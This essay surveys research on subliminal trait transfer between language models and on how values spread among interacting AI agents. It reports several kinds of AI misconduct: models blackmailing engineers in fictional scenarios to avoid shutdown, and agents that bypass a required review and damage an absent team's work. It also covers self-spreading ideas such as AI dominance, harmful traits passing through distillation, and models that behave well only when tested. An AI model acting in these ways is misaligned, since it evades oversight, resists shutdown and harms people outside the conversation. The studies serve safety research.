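Here η is the step size, and J describes how the outputs in the training data respond to small changes in the weights. The product S · Δ is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction. Since a square can't be negative, the student's step doesn't move it away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

A hypothetical model has only two weights, a and b, both zero. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on b alone. A developer makes a teacher by raising b to 0.2, which also shifts the teacher's numbers by 0.2. If a student that also starts with both weights at zero trains on those numbers, its weights rise equally until each reaches 0.1. The student then reproduces the numbers exactly and has half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student were an unrelated model, its numbers and its preference for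 owls might depend on separate weights, so it could learn the numbers without its preference changing.

The theorem covers only a single small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed. Real training takes many steps, and the owl teacher was an ordinary model following an instruction, with its weights unchanged. Later research addressed the case of an instructed teacher. It showed that the instruction works much like adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar pattern.

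### A by-product of one training method?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the effect comes from a popular fine-tuning shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. In experiments with Qwen, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, with weaker effects at higher and lower ranks. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. They could not check the OpenAI models, where the effect is strongest, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

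Feng and colleagues answered that the comparison had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Low ranks need larger steps. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred preferences best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

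Feng and colleagues suggest that LoRA and larger datasets both favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to reproduce the teacher's numbers. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier but is not necessary for it. Their main figures use whichever learning rate produced the most transfer, so the results show what can happen rather than what a developer should usually expect.

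Another finding by Nief and colleagues is more damaging to any comparison with conscience. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with a standing instruction that called the model ChatGPT. One student named the wolf 97.9 per cent of the time under that instruction, but only 0.9 per cent of the time when the instruction called it Qwen, down from 8.9 per cent before training. The student's preference depended on the instruction, much as the clerk's honesty depended on where he was when he handed in wallets only at his old office.

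### Transfer between model families

The claim that only closely related models are affected has held up in part. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, exchanged numbers between Qwen and OLMo, an American model, and found no transfer in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, detected weak transfer between unrelated models by running many more trials. They mostly used Pythia, a family of small research models, which let them vary the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical size of the effect in those students.

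| Teacher and student | Share above every comparison student | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer through numbers weakens sharply between less closely related models but sometimes persists. The strongest results between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the students got worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students, and others the reverse. The wallet equation combines the ability to teach and the ability to learn into one conversion rate, b.

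Ordinary prose transmits traits between model families more easily. For *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers had Google's Gemma write answers that showed affection for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin, among others, and removed everything that seemed to refer to them. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining text still came to favour whichever one Gemma had favoured. Feng and colleagues report that readers can often spot subtle traces of the preference in such text. Answers written by a model that admires Britain, for example, might mention rain unusually often. The influence may therefore depend on the text's meaning.

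Arthur Conmy's post *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) tested something closer to morality. Conmy used a Qwen teacher that often denies documented facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. It answered 20,000 general prompts, and Conmy removed the four that a filter flagged as sensitive to China. After training on the rest, a student based on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, denied about 35 per cent of the documented facts, up from about 1 per cent. In another test, a teacher that almost always used blackmail in a fictional office scenario raised a student's blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 per cent. The same teacher had almost no effect on a smaller student, so harmful traits do not pass to every model.

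### Traits that change on the way

Students do not always acquire their teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city, and measured how training on their outputs changed a student's preference for each of 30 options. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75 per cent of 900 comparisons, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 56 per cent, an option from the same group, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region, gained more than the favourite.

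Green is much like one of Sperber's attractors here. If moral traits behave the same way, a scrupulously honest teacher might produce a student that is merely blunt or polite. This is a guess, because Zhao and Zhong tested only simple preferences and only pairs of models with the same starting weights.

It is also unclear what a student acquires when it starts naming owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the usual experiments, in which the teacher likes something, cannot show whether the student comes to like it too or the concept just becomes more prominent. For conscience, the equivalent distinction would be between a student that lies less and one that only brings up honesty more often.

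### Whether good dispositions pass on as readily

Cloud and colleagues' theorem applies equally to good and bad traits, but researchers have mostly tested harmless preferences and misconduct. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* notes that students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned. These students were already well behaved, so the result provides little evidence about whether good conduct can spread.

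Conmy's experiment offers a better comparison. He added 660 questions about China to the training data. When the Qwen teacher answered them, the student's rate of denial rose to 48 per cent. When a more honest teacher, Google's Gemma, answered them, the rate fell to about 5 per cent. Honest answers had at least as large an effect as dishonest ones. But Gemma's answers openly discussed the subject that Conmy then tested the student on. They may also have restored honesty that the student, Llama, had before it learned from Qwen.

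Developers can also train models on text that depicts well-behaved AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares 6.9-billion-weight models that differed only in how their training text portrayed AI. More text about badly behaved AI made the models more misaligned, and more text about well-behaved AI made them less so. The differences remained after fine-tuning.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used model-written text to improve the company's own model, Claude. Claude had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained a version on documents about Anthropic's "constitution", a statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.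 In related tests, such improvements survived later training in which the model was rewarded for good answers.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on examples of good conduct with and without explanations. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases in which an AI could have acted unethically but did not. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on answers that also discussed the AI's values and ethics reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

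The most efficient training data was conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the tests. Explanations carried over to new situations better than examples did, but the results do not show that the model has what Alison Hills calls moral understanding.

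Sonnet 4 wrote much of this advice, then revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The student misbehaved in about 1 per cent of tests, and in 19 per cent when the researchers left out the revision. A model with a misconduct rate of 22 per cent had taught a copy of itself to behave much better. Most of the improvement came from the developers' choice of what to pass on.

No published study appears to have tested whether one model can inherit conscience itself from another. A suitable experiment would give a teacher model a moral standard, train a student on its outputs, and then test whether the student keeps to the standard when that means giving up a goal, after the teacher's influence ends, and when it is unobserved. The blackmail scenarios partly test the first condition, because the model can often achieve its assigned goal only by misbehaving. Later training without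 the teacher partly tests the second. The third is harder to test, since a capable model may recognise the scenario as an experiment.

### What selection does over generations

A trait may fade if each student acquires only part of it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Jan Dubiński and three colleagues started with a teacher that counted letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy and trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student, which shared the teacher's base model, rose from about 27 to 44 per cent accuracy, closing roughly a quarter of the gap. If that student taught another and the same proportion passed on, the second would close only about a sixteenth of the original gap. Cloud and colleagues warn that misalignment could pass to later versions of a model, but a trait that fades this fast would last only if something, possibly selection, restored it in each generation.

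Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes simulated selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents were language models with written strategies. They played a game in which a donor gives up some resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After each generation, the half of the agents with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before devising their own. The models' weights never changed, so strategies passed from one generation to the next only as text.

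Groups of agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more through cooperation than groups based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than those based on GPT-4o. Only the Claude groups earned even more when agents could spend resources to punish others. Results also varied widely between runs with the same model, apparently because of small differences in the first generation. Since donors could see past conduct, agents benefited from a reputation for generosity, and the experiment could not show whether any agent would have been generous if its choices had been hidden.

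All three models are out of date, and newer ones do not necessarily cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often became free riders in a public goods game, while some conventional models kept cooperating. The study did not simulate successive generations of models, so it cannot show whether selection would have made free riders more common.

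### Competition and domestication

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, successors resemble their predecessors, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all these conditions. Companies and armies under pressure from rivals will adopt whatever systems get results, and will supervise them less as supervision becomes a disadvantage. Systems that deceive people, acquire resources or make themselves hard to replace will then spread and displace those that don't.

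Hendrycks uses "selfish" much as biologists do when they describe genes. He applies it to anything that promotes its own spread at others' expense, whether or not it has selfish motives. He also doubts that the processes that made people altruistic would protect them from AI, because AI systems would have reason to return favours only while people had something to offer, and kin selection would favour AI systems that help similar systems rather than humans.

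The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI evolution is more like animal domestication. Wolves became dogs because people kept the tamer ones. Developers and buyers likewise have reasons to prefer obedient and harmless systems, and competition for customers can strengthen that preference. The shop owner in Robert Frank's example would want an unwatched machine to be as honest as an unwatched assistant. Kutasov and colleagues' work is an example of such selection, because Anthropic changed its model's training after finding that the model resorted to blackmail.

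How far this answers Hendrycks depends partly on how well developers can detect misconduct. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that behaves best in tests. If scores follow a normal distribution, that version will score about 1.5 standard deviations above average. But if conduct in tests correlates at only 0.3 with conduct when the model appears to be unobserved, the chosen version will be less than half a standard deviation better than average when unobserved. If the best scores went to models that behave well only when tested, selection would make unobserved conduct worse.

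Buyers may also want a narrower kind of good conduct than the public does. A company has good reason to avoid a sales agent that lies to it, but might profit from one that lies to customers. Market selection could therefore favour the narrow loyalty that a gang wants from its members. Laws and customer complaints can make lying to customers expensive, but only if someone discovers it.

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that escape human control and reproduce on their own. Nobody would then be choosing which systems to keep, so the comparison with domestication would no longer apply.

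## How values spread between AI agents that interact

AI agents can influence each other without any training. An agent is a language model set up to take actions with tools and exchange messages. It responds to its context, which is all the text it is working from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. A persuasive message from another agent becomes part of that text and can change what the agent does next, without changing the model's weights as distillation does.

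This matters for the third test of conscience, whether good conduct outlasts its source. If somebody clears an agent's context, the agent is again identical to a copy that never had the conversation, whereas a child who has spent a year with a mentor can't be reset to who she was before. What an agent has picked up from other agents lasts only if it writes notes to a file and reads them later, or if developers train a later model on the conversations.

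### One trained agent in a team of five

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested whether one agent trained to argue for cooperation could persuade teammates without that training. They used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, each team's members speak in turn, then vote to cooperate with the other team or defect. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. A team therefore scores more by defecting whatever the other team does, but the two teams' combined score is highest if both cooperate. The fifth, eighth and tenth rounds count three, five and ten times as much, which makes late defection tempting.

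To train the agent, the researchers had a large model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games with instructions to cooperate and persuade. They kept answers with principled reasons for cooperating and discarded those that relied on retaliation. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on the answers they kept, and they call the trained copy a seed.

Teams of five unmodified Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of the five with a seed raised cooperation to 62.2 per cent in versions of the game with stories, such as a trade war, that the seed had not seen in training. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen on general reasoning problems. One such copy raised cooperation to 41 per cent, but adding more did not raise it further. A team made up entirely of these copies cooperated in 31 per cent of rounds, and a team of only seeds in 95.6 per cent.

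Seeds vote as well as talk to their team, so some of the increase might have come from their votes. Hsing and colleagues therefore ran games in which the seeds could recommend an option but not give reasons. They also ran games in which they replaced the seeds with unmodified agents once a team had settled into stable cooperation.

| Seeds in a team of five | Free to argue | Bare recommendations only | Stable teams, before removal | Same teams, after removal |
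|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 100% | 82.5% |

With one seed, about a third of the increase remained when the seed could not argue, so most of the effect seems to come from persuasion. After hearing the discussion with one seed present, unmodified agents switched to cooperation 61 times and away from it 28 times.

However, the reported cooperation rate for teams with three silent seeds among their five members is only 50 per cent. Three votes are a majority, so these teams would always have cooperated if all three seeds had voted for cooperation every time. Perhaps seeds that could not argue for cooperation were also less likely to vote for it, in which case the comparison exaggerates the effect of their arguments on others.

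Larger teams provide better evidence of persuasion, because one vote counts for less in them. In teams of ten, a single seed raised cooperation from about 40 per cent to 98 per cent in the trade-war story and to 100 per cent in one about sharing computer chips. But in teams of five, cooperation in the trade-war story rose only from 32 to 36 per cent with one seed. Each figure comes from only five games.

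Seed agents can also spread bad conduct. The researchers used the same method to train one to argue for defection, then placed it among unmodified agents based on Meta's Llama. Cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent. The agents responded to a teammate's good arguments, whether for cooperation or for defection.

### What remained after the seeds had gone

Cooperation fell when the seeds left, but it stayed far above the 24.8 per cent rate in teams that had never had one. Almost all of it lasted in stories about a pandemic and about sharing AI safety research, while it declined more in a story about an election and in a version with no story. Hsing and colleagues conclude that the teams had neither fully internalised the norm nor merely obeyed the seeds. They suggest that some stories contain reasons to cooperate that unmodified agents can work out again for themselves.

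The result is weaker evidence of internalisation than it looks. The researchers cleared each round's discussion from the agents' context and kept only the results. After the seeds left, teammates that had seen their arguments and newcomers that had not were therefore the same unmodified model, reading much the same record. Cooperation held up best in the teams that had contained three seeds, even though newcomers were now the majority there. A record of successful cooperation may simply lead any such agent to expect more of it, as it would a human conditional cooperator.

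The choice of teams also matters because the test included only those that had already reached stable cooperation. These teams may have been playing versions of the game in which unmodified agents cooperate more readily anyway.

Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that the record of results remained, and they propose a cleaner test in which agents that once met a seed start a new game. Those agents would need to carry over some memory of the seed, because with unchanged weights and an empty context they would be no different from agents that had never met one.

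### Trading to stay alive

The study's second setting is Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which a hundred agents move around a grid gathering sugar and spice. Each agent needs both to survive but uses up one faster, so they have to trade. Either side can break a deal after agreeing to it. The researchers filled one world with trained copies and another with unmodified ones, and instructed all of them to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for the unmodified agents. Of the trained agents, 85 per cent lived to old age, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

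The trained agents applied a skill learned in one game to another. This does not show that cooperation spread between agents, because the trained population contained no unmodified agents who could have picked it up. The result does illustrate how changing an agent's weights differs from changing its context. The trained agents kept completing trades even though their instructions told them to take advantage of their partners. But completing trades also kept them alive, so this does not show that they would cooperate at a loss.

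Hsing and colleagues looked for spread in a further experiment, which mixed seeds with unmodified agents that had neutral instructions. The relevant measure is how often two unmodified agents completed a trade with each other. The rate was 34.8 per cent without seeds, 34.5 per cent when a fifth of the population were seeds, 30.2 per cent at two fifths and 38.2 per cent at one half. The improvement at one half came late. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the simulation, the rate was 55.3 per cent, against 17.9 per cent without seeds. Three quarters of the agents starved in the world without seeds, so the late figures may partly reflect which agents were still alive.

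The researchers attribute the contrast with the team game to how agents meet. Everyone in a team hears the seed at once. An agent that trades in pairs may go through several failed deals before it meets a seed, and by then it has written distrustful notes about other agents. This is much like complex contagion.

### Ideas that agents pass on

An agent told to spread an idea can persuade its teammates, but the agents it persuades don't necessarily persuade others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. Their first experiment used teams of six agents working on a shared programming project. One agent started with an idea and an instruction to spread it, and could only send private messages. At the end, another model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as converted only if the file clearly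 promoted the idea.

Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for AI welfare, were mostly harmless. The others were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people. The harmless ideas spread among agents of nearly every model tested. The idea of AI dominance took hold among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

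Agents that rejected the harmful ideas come closer to showing a conscience than those that adopted the harmless ones, because they kept to a standard while a teammate pressed them to abandon it. But they presumably got that standard from their developers' training rather than from the team.

The idea spread less when its first carrier could write to only one teammate, who then had to convince the rest. Few of the others adopted it. Suri and Watts found something similar in people, whose generosity affected direct neighbours but nobody further away.

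The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages and could save something to their files. The researchers then erased the conversation and paired any agent that had picked up the idea with a new agent. The idea could continue down the chain only if an agent wrote it down, read it again in the next session and convinced its new partner.

### How many others a carrier must meet

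Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule for when such an idea would grow in a large network. Suppose that each carrier meets n agents that don't yet have the idea and passes it on with probability p each time. It then produces np new carriers on average. This is the reproduction number again, and the idea grows if it exceeds one:

np > 1, or n > 1/p

The researchers use a p of 0.16 only as an illustration. At that value, 1/p is 6.25, so each carrier must meet at least seven others for the idea to spread. If each meets seven, every generation of carriers is 1.12 times as large as the last. If each meets ten, it is 1.6 times as large, and one carrier would lead to about 110 in the tenth generation. If each meets six, the factor is 0.96 and the idea slowly dies out.

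The rule applies only at the start of an outbreak, while carriers still have plenty of agents to convert. It also assumes that p stays the same from one generation to the next, which was mostly true in the experiments for messages that asked agents to carry out a particular action. The value of p depended heavily on where an agent had stored the message. Agents that had added it to their own standing instructions passed it on in 55 per cent of encounters, so it would spread if each carrier met two new agents. Agents that had saved it in some other file passed it on in only 17 per cent of encounters, so each would need to meet six. Many of these agents never mentioned the message to the next agent.

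The researchers measured these rates with messages they had selected for spreading well, among agents that had little to do except talk. Ordinary ideas should spread much less among busy agents.

### Messages that change on the way

Ideas often changed as they passed from agent to agent along a chain. A message about AI supremacy turned into a readiness to wait for humans to say what they wanted. A call for AI rights was reduced to a custom of treating the next agent as real. A message about American dominance became a note about how much the agents depended on a particular kind of computer system.

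Papadopoulos and colleagues identify two causes of the changes in the message. The agents' existing instructions to be helpful blended with the new message, and each agent retold the message in its own words, usually in a form it was more likely to accept. Messages that agents copied word for word changed much less. This fits Dan Sperber's view that people rebuild ideas rather than copy them.

In some chains, agents kept recruiting others at the same rate after the original belief had nearly disappeared. By then, they were mainly passing on the practice of passing something on. This is a problem for anyone hoping to spread a conscience this way, because a conscience needs a definite standard. If a chain starts with an honest agent, the group ten agents later might still tell newcomers to remember something but no longer know that it was honesty.

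Agents almost never adopted a self-spreading idea if their instructions included a short paragraph warning about such ideas, even when the researchers searched for messages that would get past the warning. Warned agents often persuaded the agent carrying the idea to delete the message from its own files, so resistance spread as well. Agents also resisted more when they believed they were on a social network, where they had less reason to trust a stranger. Having a task helped mainly by distracting carriers, who tended to forget to pass the idea on.

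These ideas pass the third test in a limited sense, because they persisted through as many as ten encounters after the first carrier had dropped out. More generally, a goal can outlast the conversation in which an agent acquired it if the agent's memory brings it back in later sessions. But the agent retains the goal only by rereading it, so if someone deletes the memory entry, the agent loses the goal.

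### Bad company

Agents may also pick up a general outlook without anyone arguing for it. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In each of five rounds, three agents talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after the game, one of them answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, including agreeableness and the belief that the end justifies the means.

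In some games, all three players had the same instructions, which described them as competitive and told them to follow the rules. In others, one opponent had instructions to win by any means, including lying, and the other had instructions to value cooperation. The table shows how the first player's scores on two of the traits changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Agreeableness, identical players | Agreeableness, mixed players | "End justifies means", identical players | "End justifies means", mixed players |
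|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +19 | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 | −17 | −32 | +10 | +31 |
| Qwen2.5 | +4 | +3 | −7 | −7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

DeepSeek and Llama became more antisocial, but the other two models did not show the same pattern. About two thirds of DeepSeek's rise in the last column also occurred when no player had malicious instructions, so playing a competitive game was apparently enough to produce that part. Only the remainder of a model's rise can be contagion from the malicious player, and this remainder was large for Llama.

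The evidence consists of answers to a questionnaire, and an agent that has just played a ruthless game may still be answering in character. Chang and colleagues did not change any weights, and they asked the questions with the game still in the agent's context, so the results cannot show whether the new outlook would last if the game were removed.

Chang and colleagues tried to reverse the change by repeating the agent's instructions during the game, but this made it worse. Llama's agreeableness fell by 46 points instead of 32. The instructions may have been part of the problem, since they repeatedly described the agent as a competitive player. The researchers add that a model has many tendencies from its training that its instructions never mention. When they also reminded the agent of statements it had agreed with before the game, such as that one should treat people with kindness, its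 agreeableness fell by only 6 points. So the model had not lost its earlier values, and a reminder in the context could bring them back.

### Agreement without influence

Agents can end up sharing an outlook without catching it from one another. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people values taken from real respondents to the World Values Survey. Some were meant to be traditional and others secular, and some to put security first and others self-expression. Each then had about six conversations on average, with a series of partners, about topics such as the retirement age or water limits for farmers, and kept a summary of each conversation.

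The researchers had another model judge which values the characters expressed. By a strict standard, only 44.2 per cent of characters played by GPT-4o showed their assigned values in the first two conversations, compared with 44.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.1 per cent for the smaller Gemma 4. Between 1.9 and 6.4 per cent of characters changed over the remaining conversations. Most of the failure therefore came at the start, before conversation partners had much time to influence the characters, though they may already have had some effect in the first two conversations.

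The models mostly expressed traditional, security-minded values from the beginning, whatever character they had been told to play. Characters with both values made up 10.3 per cent of the population by design, but by the end they made up 18.4 per cent with GPT-4o and nearly 40 per cent with each of the other two models. A researcher who compared only the assigned values with the final ones would get the impression that the characters had converged by talking to each other.

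Leaving out the characters' age, country and other personal details raised GPT-4o's figure to 71 per cent, in a smaller sample. Characters told to be persuasive were the least faithful to their values. Atif and colleagues suspect that the model then uses whichever argument sounds most convincing. If so, an agent trying to spread a value may be especially likely to misstate it.

Cooperation can come from the models in the same way. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents with 40 units each decided over ten rounds how much to put into a common fund. If the fund fell short of 120, a disaster might destroy everything they had kept. Four of the five models tested contributed even when there was no risk of disaster, so contributing could only make the agent poorer. When the partners' behavior made any contribution a loss, for example because they gave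 nothing, no model chose the best strategy, which was to give nothing. Two models kept giving even after the outcome was settled.

This looks like good conduct at the models' own expense, but it takes almost no account of circumstances. Several models correctly identified which choice paid better at a given level of risk, yet kept contributing about the same amount. Most gave less at zero risk once a sentence in their instructions said that only their own cash mattered. Huynh and colleagues call the habit of contributing a default and make no claim about the reasoning behind it. A group of cooperative agents is therefore no evidence that any of them made the others cooperate.

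### Copying the successful

Some simulations let agents see how well others are doing, which is closer to how people learn from their peers. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents live off a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, which runs out if they take too much. Nobody tells them how the stock grows back. They can learn from other agents' results, and each round they can propose a rule for the group and vote on the proposals.

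The researchers then removed one or both of these channels. Societies with neither channel lasted 16.2 rounds on average before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Those that could learn only from peers' results lasted 17.6 rounds, and those with only the vote lasted 27.1. Societies that began with selfish attitudes lasted longest with only the vote, at 38.2 rounds out of a possible 50.

Learning from successful peers helped little because the most successful agent in the short run may be the one that has overfished, and copying it ruins everyone in the long run. A stated rule gave agents a common standard that did not depend on who was doing best at the time. But the group announced the winning rule again every round, so the experiment cannot show whether agents would have kept following it once the announcements stopped.

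Huynh and colleagues found a related problem when they calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. Everyone in a group shares the same fund and risk, so whoever contributes least ends up richest. If two agents start with 40 units each and give 10 and 20, they keep 30 and 20 when the group meets its target. In a population of one group of six, copying therefore favoured the model that gave least, and groups missed their target more often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random into groups, copying favoured a model that gave exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. Groups with enough contributors then did better than groups without, an advantage that theories of group selection rely on.

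### Helping a colleague past the rules

Agents can be kind to each other and still disregard a norm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied agents that work on separate tasks in the same collection of files. Each agent may edit its own files but must ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. The reviewer approves only changes that do no harm to other teams. Sometimes the reviewer is unavailable and an agent that needs a change is stuck, but the colleague who owns the file could make it without review.

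Nobody had told the agents to help each other, and they shared no reward. Across four models, they still did such favours in 58.8 per cent of runs on a purpose-built benchmark and in 95 per cent on one adapted from realistic software projects. Some tasks were designed so that the obvious way to help would damage an absent team's work. A safe way to help always existed on those tasks, but 43.7 per cent of completed favours caused the damage.

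An agent that helps without being asked and gains nothing by it seems prosocial, at least in its conduct. The agents looked after the colleague who was writing to them, but the absent team, like the owner of a lost wallet, wasn't there to object. A person with a conscience about the review rule would have waited, or at least checked who else might suffer.

The experiment is also relevant to the first test, whether conduct holds when nobody is watching. The agents bypassed the review procedure when the reviewer was away, as we would expect if they had only learned to satisfy the reviewer. But the reviewer's absence also blocked the only approved way to do the work, so the agents had a practical reason to bypass review as well as an opportunity. A more direct test would leave the approved route open but slow, and tell the agents that nobody would ever check which route they took.

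The other experiments are weaker evidence of how agents behave when unobserved. Teammates in the Red-Black Game hear one another's recommendations, and players in Huynh and colleagues' game see every contribution, so the agents might cooperate because others are watching.

### Agents outside the laboratory

At its peak, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of them interacting. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts there to launch ideas that would spread themselves, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. In their own experiments on a local imitation of the site, they could not produce an idea that spread through posts alone. The experiments suggest three reasons: agents distrusted what they read there, unrelated posts diluted the message, and agents that adopted the idea reposted it in a weaker form. The researchers achieved moderate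 spread with one model only by also using conventional malware.

The lack of a successful outbreak is reassuring about ideas designed to spread, but it is weak evidence against slower changes. If agents on such a site gradually became more polite or more cynical, researchers would have no message to trace. They would have to compare the agents with similar ones that had not joined. But the owners who sign their agents up may have already given them a certain character, so the comparison would face the same difficulty that Shalizi and Thomas described in human friendships.

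Choudhury and colleagues refer to a recent case at OpenAI in which agents coordinated without authorisation. Coordination alone cannot show how much the agents influenced one another, because agents with similar training and the same assignment might take the same step independently. Two friends might likewise both jump off a bridge because it is collapsing.
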